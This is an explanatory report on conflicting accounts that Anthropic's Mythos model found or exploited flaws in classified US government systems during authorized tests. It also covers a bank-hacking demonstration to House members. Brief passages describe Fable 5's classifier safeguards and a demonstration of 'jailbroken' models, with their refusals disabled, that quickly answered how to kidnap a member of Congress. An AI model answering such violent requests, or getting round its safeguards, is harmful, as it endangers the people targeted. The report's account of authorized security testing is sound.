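# Anthropic's Mythos and the vulnerabilities found in classified US government systems, June 2026

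## Background: Mythos, classified systems and authorized security testing

Mythos is a line of artificial intelligence models that the American company Anthropic withholds from general release because they are skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. At a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that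 time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Much of the difference between the two accounts depends on what a few security terms mean and what Mythos is.

### The Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude assistant, announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model and attributes its security skills to its strength at coding and reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) presents finding vulnerabilities as the model's purpose. This difference matters for forecasting because, if the skill comes with general coding ability, other developers' models will acquire it too, whether or not anyone sets out to build a hacking tool.

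Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because attackers could have used it to find and exploit software flaws. Over several weeks of use, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them with almost no human direction. The company said it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that until then it would supply the model only to organizations that would use it for defense.

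The security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie granted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay published on April 17, that Anthropic's decision to hold the model back looked responsible. But they objected that a private company was deciding alone whose infrastructure would be defended first, and that the public had seen a selection of successes without the false-alarm rate needed to judge them.

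On June 9 Anthropic launched two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to carry out the high-risk requests.

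Mythos 5 has no such block on cybersecurity work. At first, only organizations that already had Mythos Preview could move to it. Anthropic told them to expect a model comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

Anthropic's publicly expressed confidence in its safeguards changed quickly. On June 2, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. One week later, it judged Fable's safeguards robust enough. Three days after that, a government directive led the company to disable both new models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government has since lifted the export controls on Mythos 5. Mythos is now at version 5.2, which is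 still open only to vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Most published accounts of the classified test refer to "Mythos" without specifying a version. Mythos Preview is more likely, since Mythos 5 had launched only two days before Warner spoke. This isn't certain, because US government testers had spent part of the preceding weeks probing Fable 5's safeguards, so some officials had worked with the newer model before its launch.

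### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic provides access to Mythos, began on the same day as Mythos Preview. Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

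Partners use the model to look for weaknesses in their own software and in open-source software they rely on. They may also use it for penetration testing, a simulated attack that shows how someone might exploit a weakness. By June, Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming they were real, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and getting fixes written and installed. That month it expanded access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, increasing the representation of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code governments use.

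The US government's role is less clear. Glasswing is a company program with no government agency among its launch partners, although Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defense, had no access to Mythos while other agencies were already using it. By late June, The Next Web listed CISA and parts of the intelligence community among the bodies testing it. The claim that the tests on classified systems ran through Glasswing comes from the anonymous official who spoke to the Associated Press.

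### Vulnerability, exploit and red-team exercise

Suppose a small water company's staff sign in through a web page with a link that sends a reset code to people who forget their passwords. A programmer reading the software notices that the page checks that a reset code is genuine but fails to check whose account it belongs to.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *vulnerability* in its glossary as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a long-established center that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as causes, in addition to bad code. For example, a login page with no coding errors is still vulnerable if nobody has changed the factory password.

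So far the programmer only suspects an error in a few lines of code and has not gained access to anything. A second check elsewhere may catch the error, or the page may respond only to computers inside the office. *Vulnerability*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, explains that a vulnerability does no harm by itself, because harm also requires someone able to exploit it and a way to reach it.

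The programmer then sets up a private copy of the site, requests a reset code for her own account, and submits it with the manager's name. The copy accepts the code and she signs in as the manager. She now has an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access. Getting from the first stage to the second might take her ten minutes, or she might never manage it, so "within hours" is hard to interpret without knowing which stage the speaker means.

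Finally, the water company runs a red-team exercise to learn how bad the problem would be in practice. It hires outside testers, gives them written permission, and agrees with them on dates and on equipment they must leave alone. The testers use the exploit on the real page, sign in as the manager, try to reach the pump controls from there, and see whether anyone in the company notices. Doing this without the owner's consent would be a crime. Afterward, the testers report what the company needs to repair.

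NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organization's work, under conditions that reflect the real world. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a Red Team attacks, a Blue Team defends and a neutral White Team referees. The Red Team's job is to demonstrate what a successful attack would do and which defenses hold. An agency that gives a model its source code and asks for a list of bugs has run a worthwhile test, but not a red-team exercise by this definition. The Next Web applied the term to the work on classified systems. The Associated Press, citing an official, used the broader phrase "testing exercise", which could describe either arrangement. Both accounts say the agencies took part in testing their own systems, so the testing had their consent.

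### Classified systems and the air gap

The US government sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. A computer system is classified once a responsible official approves it to hold information at one of these levels. The approval covers the whole setup, including the building, the cabling and the users' security clearances.

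There are many classified systems. The military's SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, JWICS serves the intelligence agencies at Top Secret, and individual agencies and contractors run smaller networks. The Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body responsible for security policy on these systems, addressed its *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* to all federal departments, agencies, bureaus and offices and to their supporting contractors. Taken literally, a statement about "almost all" classified systems therefore refers to a large and scattered collection of networks with many owners.

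These systems are normally separated from the public internet. The strictest form of separation is an air gap, which means the protected system has no network connection to the outside. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that people move data in and out by copying it to a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carrying it across. Some classified systems are less isolated. SIPRNet and JWICS link offices around the world over encrypted lines, and some networks exchange files with less secret ones through guard devices that inspect whatever passes. Carrying drives also has risks. In 2008, malicious software got into the US military's classified networks from an infected flash drive plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East.

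Much of the software behind the air gap is the kind found in any large office. Classified networks run Windows and Linux, commercial databases, and routers from the usual manufacturers, and Amazon and Microsoft operate separate cloud regions for secret government work. Agencies use commercial products because writing an operating system for a single customer would be very expensive, and the result would lack the years of scrutiny and repair that popular software receives. Staff and contractors also already know the commercial tools.

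A flaw in a common operating system therefore exists on both sides of the air gap. Isolation keeps outsiders from reaching the flaw but doesn't fix it, and it can delay patching because someone has to carry each update across the gap and test it before installing it. An authorized tester working inside the gap doesn't have to cross it to reach these flaws.

Schneier and Lie argued in their essay that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as the Linux kernel and the major browsers, and that Mythos is probably weakest on custom-built and older specialized systems. If they are right, Mythos should find flaws fastest in the commercial software on a classified network and have more trouble with software that an agency wrote for itself. The official's published remarks do not identify the software in which Mythos found vulnerabilities, so this remains untested.

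### The three officials

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat elected to the Senate in November 2008, is vice chairman of the Select Committee on Intelligence. That post goes to the minority party and brings regular access to classified briefings. Warner also sits on the Banking Committee, according to his office, and he made his remark about Mythos at one of that committee's public hearings.

Warner's source, General Joshua Rudd, heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified systems, while Cyber Command conducts the military's operations in computer networks. Rudd took charge of both on March 20, 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. NSA's *General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* describes a career in the Army's Special Forces, followed by senior posts at Indo-Pacific Command, most recently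 as its deputy commander. Rudd was in a position to know the results of tests on classified systems, but the statement that made news is Warner's account of what Rudd had told him.

Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, which oversees the department that contains CISA. He became chairman in July 2025, according to his office's *Garbarino Marks One Year as Chairman of House Committee on Homeland Security* (2026). Before that, he was the senior Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee. He also sits on the Financial Services Committee, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Andrew Garbarino (R‑NY)*.

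Garbarino was involved in a separate episode. He attended a closed-door demonstration, and The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos against a banking system there. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) traces the story to a Punchbowl News report of June 26, two weeks after Warner spoke. The two episodes are easy to confuse because both became public in the same month.

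### Timeline, April to June 2026

- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **April 21:** Axios reports that CISA lacks access to Mythos while other agencies use it.
- **June 2:** Anthropic expands Glasswing; President Trump signs an order creating voluntary pre-release testing of advanced models.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
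- **June 11:** Warner tells the Senate Banking Committee what he says Rudd told him about Mythos.
- **June 12:** The government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone.
- **June 23:** The Associated Press publishes the anonymous official's account of the tests.
- **June 26:** Punchbowl News reports on the closed-door demonstration that Garbarino attended.

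## The closed-door demonstration to the House Homeland Security Committee

On May 13, 2026, Anthropic staff demonstrated Mythos behind closed doors to members of the House Homeland Security Committee. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, told Punchbowl News in late June, according to The News International's *It's scary* (2026).

Garbarino was reacting to this demonstration, not to the test on classified systems, although he spoke within days of the Associated Press report on that test. He and the other committee members had watched company employees use the model on what he called a bank. His remarks in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) do not mention classified systems.

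### The April briefings

In December 2025, Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, the Anthropic group that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, testified at a public hearing of the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. By March the committee was holding most of its meetings with AI companies in private, which its spokesperson Anna Holland told Axios would "allow for more substantive discussions." A meeting with Anthropic that month was mostly about distillation and export controls.

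In late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company and OpenAI each gave the committee's staff a classified briefing on their new models. An aide quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* said the briefings covered critical infrastructure security and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The aide's account does not suggest that the staff saw a model at work.

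House members did see a demonstration of AI models that week, but the presenters were researchers from NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security center on terrorism, not Anthropic. On April 22, they let lawmakers try "jailbroken" models, whose built-in refusals had been disabled. The researchers concealed the models' names. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that Garbarino asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

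Two months later, Raw Story described a kidnapping plan as part of Anthropic's demonstration, though the Punchbowl passage it quoted mentioned only "one unspecified model". The reported time had also changed from three seconds to thirty. The example almost certainly comes from the April session, which was mostly about information that could help someone plan violence. Mythos raised a different concern, that a model could carry out a technical attack itself.

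### What members saw on May 13

CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, citing The Hill for the names, reports that Graham led the May 13 session with Josh Tilstra, of Anthropic's national security programs and policy team. No full list of the members present is public. Garbarino and Lou Correa, a California Democrat, attended. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, did not, and neither did the cybersecurity subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, or its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez. Ramirez's office said her staff would brief her afterward.

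Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* quotes an unnamed committee aide who attended and said members saw how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". The aide called it one of the first live demonstrations to Congress and argued that federal agencies should have such models so that they can repair flaws before criminals or foreign governments exploit them. In describing the demonstration, the aide did not mention an exploit, a bank or stolen money.

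Correa went further the same day. He told Politico that Anthropic had shown "how to break into my bank account" (Nickel and Miller, 2026, *New era of cyber threats*). He said the presenters had used the AI to analyze weaknesses in the code "of certain areas", and that with such a weakness "they would be able to break in". His use of "would" leaves it unclear whether Mythos carried out a theft in front of the members or the presenters explained what the flaw would allow.

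Later in May, another Politico article, *What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington*, summarized Correa's remarks by saying that Mythos had been able to break into his bank account "with ease". Someone who read only this version could easily think Mythos had entered his real account, which his original remarks do not establish.

According to a second person familiar with the session, members also asked Anthropic how the United States could keep its lead in computing power and prevent China from getting advanced chips. They discussed what models like Mythos would mean for water systems and for state and local governments. They also asked whether the company's legal dispute with the Pentagon was affecting its dealings with civilian agencies.

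The press and public could not attend, but none of the published reports describes the session as classified. Closing a meeting to the public does not by itself allow members to discuss classified information there. CyberScoop reported that committee Democrats separately asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, but it did not give their reasons. The committee's June summary of its work on AI lists no such briefing, but it also leaves out the classified staff briefings in April, so the omission does not show that Anthropic never gave one.

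Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment. The people who described the demonstration did not say what software Mythos attacked, how long the model took, what instructions and tools it had, or whether anyone was defending the target. They also did not say which version of Mythos was used, though Mythos Preview was the only one Anthropic had announced by then.

### Garbarino's bank example

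About six weeks after the demonstration, Garbarino described it at "Fly Out Day", a Punchbowl News event held in the week before June 28. He said that Anthropic had instructed Mythos to look for a weakness in a bank and "empty accounts", and that the model "went and did it". He added that Mythos could also find and fix the flaw, and did so.

Garbarino's account covers the discovery of a vulnerability, a working exploit, the damage an attacker would want to cause, and the repair. The aide's covers only the discovery, and Correa's goes further than the aide's but not as far as Garbarino's. Even the committee's background note, printed below Garbarino's remarks, describes a demonstration of how AI can "find software vulnerabilities".

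Both descriptions could be accurate. A model has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, and an aide who wanted agencies to have Mythos had reason to emphasize the defensive half. Correa's same-day remarks also support Garbarino's recollection that the demonstration involved bank accounts. How much the model did on its own is less certain, because Garbarino was speaking from memory and had told Politico that day only that Anthropic "showed us how it works", including as a defensive tool.

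No published account identifies the system used. Garbarino said "a bank", and The News International wrote "a banking system" when retelling his remarks. Either phrase could describe a working bank or a mock-up with invented customers and balances. No one has reported a loss or said that a real institution took part, so the example is not evidence that Mythos took money from anyone.

In July 2025, Kevin Troy of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team showed a House roundtable a simulated attack based on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, according to Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting. A simulation would also be an ordinary way to show a bank theft, but the earlier event doesn't establish whether Anthropic used one in May.

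### What one demonstration can prove

Washington was already worried about banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that, in the week Mythos Preview was announced, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the risks of the model and others like it. Emptying an account is also easier for non-specialists to understand than most software attacks. A bank was therefore a good example for the audience, but not necessarily a representative test of what Mythos can do.

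If Garbarino's account is right, a general-purpose AI model found a flaw, used it to steal money and repaired it at least once. That is a significant ability, but the demonstration can't show how often Mythos would succeed elsewhere. Even if Anthropic had picked a banking system at random and given the model a single attempt, one success would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any success rate above 5%.

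Presenters also normally choose their targets deliberately. They can try several in advance and show the one on which the model works best. The audience doesn't see the failed attempts, so the demonstration would look much the same whether Mythos could break into most banking software or only the example shown.

Anthropic ran the demonstration live in front of members of Congress, which would have been a large risk if Mythos usually failed on the chosen target. The members could reasonably conclude that the model was fairly dependable on that system. They had much less basis for judging how it would do against a working bank, where staff watch for intruders and fraud checks may stop unusual transfers.

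Anthropic also had an interest in making a strong impression, because it was selling access to the model and fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation. That is a good reason to want results from testers who choose their own targets and report the failures, though it does not suggest that anyone rigged the demonstration.

Anthropic was arguably showing members what was possible rather than trying to measure it. Garbarino took the presenters' message to be "This is where we are, guys", a warning meant to get Congress to act before an attack. One success is enough for that purpose, because a single genuine counterexample would disprove a member's belief that only an expert human hacker could rob a bank through its software. Garbarino also told Punchbowl that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on", as Raw Story reported, and a table of success rates might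 have done less than the demonstration to change that.

This reply is convincing as long as people draw only the modest conclusion. Garbarino went further and said that anyone who watched such a demonstration would see very clearly "that we need to act soon". How soon depends on how many real systems are exposed and when attackers will have a comparable model, and the demonstration could not show either.

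### The "computer speed" argument

Garbarino mainly argued that the United States cannot keep defending its networks "at human speed" while attackers use "computer speed". If a model can find and exploit a flaw with little human work, an attacker can try many more targets, and defenders who still look for flaws by hand will fall behind. He said Congress usually reacts after something has gone wrong, and by then it would be too late, so he wanted defenders to have models like Mythos before the attacks begin.

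The argument also depends on how far behind attackers are. On the day of the demonstration, Garbarino said China could be only six to twelve months behind, according to Nickel and Miller. If he was right, defenders had only a short time to search their own systems with a better tool than their opponents had. There was less reason to hurry if attackers were much further behind. Lawmakers could learn very little about Chinese models from a demonstration of an American one, so this part of the argument has to rest on other evidence.

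Finding flaws is only part of defense, and repairing them can be harder. At the same event, Garbarino said that water utilities and power plants run systems that "were never supposed to be digital", some with vulnerabilities that it might not be possible to fix. Even if a model finds such a flaw in minutes, the operator is left with slow and expensive options, such as disconnecting or replacing the equipment. Where a repair is possible, it still has to be tested. A bank, for example, would have to check that it didn't interrupt customers' payments before installing it. Anthropic had similarly found that, for its Glasswing partners, confirming and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

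This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Defenders who learn of a flaw first can start the slow repairs earlier and decide which systems to isolate in the meantime. But giving them Mythos would speed up the search for flaws far more than the repairs, so the model alone would not let them work at "computer speed."

In remarks published by the House Homeland Security Committee, Garbarino raised the possibility of someone turning off a gas pipeline or increasing the chlorine in a town's water. He was describing private roundtables on the risks to utilities, and these examples, his most alarming, did not come from the May 13 demonstration. Raw Story presented them as things that people with access to Mythos might do. Both fears are reasonable, but no one has reported that Anthropic showed the committee such an attack.

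Garbarino told Punchbowl, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." Ogles said in May that he planned a subcommittee hearing related to Mythos. In June, the subcommittee held a hearing on AI and network security. Witnesses came from Google, the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the security company Corridor and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, but none came from Anthropic. Its next hearing on frontier AI is on December 10, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*, and will be open to the public.

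## Senator Warner's statement and its correction

Senator Mark Warner spoke publicly about Mythos at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic's closed session with the House committee. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this had happened "not in weeks but in hours", and he attributed the information to the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. The Associated Press wrote that Warner had "briefly mentioned" the testing.

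The remark attracted little notice for more than a week. When it spread on the weekend of June 20, many people sharing it wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, which Warner had not said. Three corrections followed within days, and they differ on what was wrong with his remark.

### The June 11 hearing

The hearing was mainly about the economics of AI and competition with China. The Senate Banking Committee's official notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), announced an open session with a live webcast and four witnesses: Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association; David Feith of the Hudson Institute and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, both think tanks; and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

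Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wanted to discuss how AI could help small businesses, lower household costs and keep the country ahead of its rivals, according to the committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, focused on advanced chips reaching China and the financial risks of the AI boom. She and other members also called for the committee to take up a bipartisan bill on chip exports, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

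None of the witnesses worked for the NSA, Cyber Command or Anthropic, so none was in a position to confirm or qualify Warner's claim. Legis1, a political news service, considered the hearing's defining feature to be the absence of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had declined Warren's invitation. Its long account also covers borrowing for data centers and rising electricity prices, but omits the remark about Mythos.

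PBS streamed the hearing to the public alongside an Associated Press article by Huamani (2026), *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*.

### What Warner said

The central sentence is well attested, since the Associated Press and *The Economist* quoted it in the same words. The evidence for the sentences around it is much thinner. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* prints a longer passage but cites no transcript and gives no time in the recording. In that passage, Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic", repeats what the NSA chief had told him, and argues that the country cannot rely on voluntary testing when a company might have "a less ethical CEO".

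Some evidence supports the passage. Its middle matches the Associated Press quotation word for word, and other journalists agree on Warner's aim. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes him as arguing for faster testing of advanced models before release, without condemning Anthropic.

But the blogger is careless elsewhere about who said what. The post credits Warner with a comparison between AI and encryption, but Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* quotes it as *The Economist*'s own prose, in the two sentences before Warner's name appears. The blogger also refers to Rudd's "testimony", although Rudd was not a witness. "Thank God it was Anthropic" may well be genuine, but its attribution to Warner needs to be checked against the recording before it is quoted.

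Even the well-attested sentence is ambiguous. "Our classified systems" could mean those of the NSA and Cyber Command if Warner was repeating Rudd's words, or every classified system the United States has if he was paraphrasing. Reporters chose one reading without mentioning the other. Security Affairs wrote of systems managed by the two organizations Rudd leads, while International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* extended the claim to the whole country.

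"Almost all" is also unclear. International Business Times UK wrote that Mythos had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against", but Warner is not on record as including that qualification. If Rudd meant only the tested systems, the claim could mean that Mythos penetrated nine of ten systems the testers selected, and nobody could infer much from that about untested systems.

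### From Rudd to *The Economist*

Rudd's conversation with Warner is the least documented step. International Business Times UK calls it a private briefing, which is plausible given Warner's post on the Intelligence Committee. But no one has published its date, location, attendees or a record of what Rudd said.

Interpreting the claim requires details such as which systems the agencies chose and what access they gave the model. Rudd may have left these out, or Warner may have known them and withheld them. Warner could not properly have disclosed them at an open hearing, because the government can classify the weaknesses of its national security systems. The brevity of his remark is therefore poor evidence that he misunderstood what he heard.

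Warner used the information to argue for mandatory testing of advanced models, and he needed a short, striking example of what one of them could do. According to the Associated Press, he attributed the information to the head of the two agencies. Journalists identified that person as Rudd.

On June 14, *The Economist* published an article by Shashank Joshi, its defence editor, about the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic. A reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, gave its headline as "Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic". Joshi described encryption as potent but narrow, then used Warner's remark to illustrate how much more AI could do.

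He quoted Warner accurately and made clear that Warner said he had heard this from Rudd. But the passage that Security Affairs reproduces does not mention the banking hearing or the argument for testing, or indicate that the agencies had given permission for Mythos's work.

### The posts of June 20 and 21

The article went largely unnoticed for about a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. Then, over the weekend of June 20 and 21, social media users began sharing the quotation without the article. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that they rephrased it as "NSA confirms a breach". Virtual Uncle describes a screenshot captioned "BREAKING: NSA confirms".

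These posts added an official confirmation that the NSA had never given. They also left out Warner, the only person who had spoken on the record, and the fact that the information was secondhand.

The word "breach" also changed how the event appeared, because it usually means that an outsider got in without permission. Some users concluded that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Warner's own phrase, "broke into", suggested the same thing, but security testers also use it for a successful authorized attack, and the sentence that circulated did not make clear which he meant.

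Some posts contained errors that made the event sound less serious. Virtual Uncle noticed early ones that referred to "classified test systems". Warner's quoted sentence does not contain the word "test", and an authorized test of real systems differs from an attack on systems built for testing.

A Hacker News user submitted *The Economist*'s article under a title taken from the quotation. One reader complained that the title did not match the article and was probably missing a lot of context. Another replied that popular posts on the site often had different titles from the articles they linked to. Much of the discussion was about the state of government security, on which Joshi had only quoted one sentence.

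Some news outlets made similar changes. On June 21, International Business Times UK attributed the claim to the NSA chief in its headline, though the article credited Warner and noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed it. The same day, Mishra (2026) dropped "almost" from the headline of a summary for the news app Inshorts, *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, and wrote that Rudd had told Warner about "the breach".

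Inshorts directed readers who wanted more to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. If RT was also Mishra's source, the information had passed from Rudd through Warner, *The Economist* and RT to Inshorts, and only Warner had heard it directly from Rudd.

### Joshi's two clarifications

Joshi responded on June 21 in an X post that Straight Arrow quotes. "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think," he wrote. He said the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He said he had included the line to give a sense of the model's potency, and that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats".

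Joshi was correcting how he had presented Warner's remark. He did not say that he had misquoted Warner, and International Business Times UK reports that he stood by the quotation. He also did not cite anyone who had seen the test. His comments about other tools and particular conditions were an informed judgment, as "I think" and "surely" indicate. They are a good reason to be cautious about the remark, but they are not evidence of how the test was run.

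Joshi attributed his next clarification to a US official. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) described the post on June 24, and a copy on Hacker News appears to give its wording. The official told Joshi that Warner "misunderstood" Rudd. Rudd did use the "hours, not weeks" wording, the official said, but Mythos was part of a red-team effort to test the security of internal networks. According to Defense One, the official added that the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because they had been authorized to do so through Project Glasswing.

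The correction partly supports Warner, though many readers probably took it as a retraction. Warner had been the only public source for what Rudd had said until the official agreed that Rudd had spoken about Mythos, that the work involved internal networks, and that Rudd had contrasted hours with weeks. If the official is right, Warner did not invent the claim about speed.

It is much less clear what he misunderstood. The post seems to imply that he mistook a test for a real intrusion, since its only correction is that Mythos was red-teaming, but that is hard to believe. If the NSA had told the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee that a company's product had entered most of the country's secret networks without permission, he would hardly have mentioned it in passing at a hearing on innovation and affordability. He was also using the example to argue for testing, and the Associated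 Press understood him to be describing a test.

More likely, the misunderstanding was about how many systems Mythos had affected or how far it had got into them. The wording on Hacker News covers neither point.

### The Associated Press report

The official who spoke to the Associated Press on June 23 said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. If Mythos only identified the vulnerabilities in that time, Warner was wrong to say that it broke in within hours.

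The official's denial, as the Associated Press reported it, was narrow. The official did not say that Mythos had failed to exploit the flaws or that it had never got in. Mythos might have needed days to exploit them, or the testers might have asked only for a list of weaknesses. The statement would be true even if Mythos had exploited some of the flaws within hours and the official was only warning reporters not to assume so.

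The official also did not accuse Warner of misunderstanding anything. The Associated Press printed the two statements one after the other without comparing them. It described the systems as highly sensitive and secure but did not say how many there were or which agencies owned them.

Joshi's source and the Associated Press's source give slightly different accounts. Red-team testers normally try to get into a system, so it would be unusual for an exercise to stop once Mythos had found some flaws. Both accounts could be true if Mythos found flaws within hours and the red team, with or without the model's help, exploited some of them later. They could also both be true if one of the officials used "red-teaming" loosely to mean any search for weaknesses, as many people in the AI industry do.

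Joshi and the Associated Press each cited "a US official" without giving a name or agency. Both officials mentioned Project Glasswing, and they could be the same person, so they can't be counted as two independent sources. Neither account makes clear whether the official took part in the test, read its results, or was in the room when Rudd spoke to Warner.

The officials' motives are also difficult to judge. Anyone protecting the NSA's reputation would prefer "certain vulnerabilities" to "almost all", because it makes the agency's networks seem more secure. But the administration had just restricted Mythos on national security grounds, and an official defending that decision would have had no reason to understate the model's abilities.

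The NSA and a spokesman for Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. Neither refusal supports one version over the other. The NSA had good reason not to discuss flaws in classified systems, whether Mythos had broken into nearly all the systems or found only a few flaws. Anthropic had worked with the agencies on the tests, and correcting Warner's account would have disclosed something about their defenses.

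Neither Warner nor Rudd is known to have replied publicly to the corrections. The Associated Press report contains no response from Warner and does not indicate whether reporters asked for one. On August 4, Warner and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging whether an AI model threatens national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). That complaint does not show whether he stands by his June statement. A direct answer from him would be stronger evidence than another anonymous account, since he heard Rudd himself.

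### How much of the claim survives

The speed is the best-supported part of the claim. Warner and both officials mentioned hours, though they disagreed on what Mythos did in that time. Nobody has explained what "weeks" referred to. Virtual Uncle and Straight Arrow both assume a comparison with human testers, which is the natural reading, but Rudd might have been comparing Mythos with older software or the agency's expectations.

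Perhaps Rudd said that Mythos had found, within hours, flaws that would normally take weeks to find, and Warner described this as breaking into the systems. This is an inference that relies on anonymous sources, but it would explain how an official could confirm Rudd's wording and still say that Warner had misunderstood him. The mistake is easy to make because people outside the security field often treat finding a vulnerability and exploiting it as the same thing.

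Warner may instead have repeated Rudd correctly, and the officials may then have played the result down. Their published remarks do not rule this out, but they make it less likely, because an official who wanted only to calm the public could have said that the test was authorized without also confirming "hours, not weeks."

Warner is still the only source for "almost all". No official has publicly repeated the claim, denied it or given a number. A commenter on Hacker News guessed that Rudd's information was originally about one severe vulnerability in a critical system and a belief that Mythos could find similar ones in the others. If so, a prediction about most systems was later reported as something that had already happened.

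A simpler possibility is that the testers examined only a few networks and found a serious flaw in a common operating system. Classified networks share a great deal of commercial software, so one such flaw could affect nearly all of them. Both explanations are speculation, but either could have given "almost all" some basis without Mythos entering one network after another.

### Errors in the coverage

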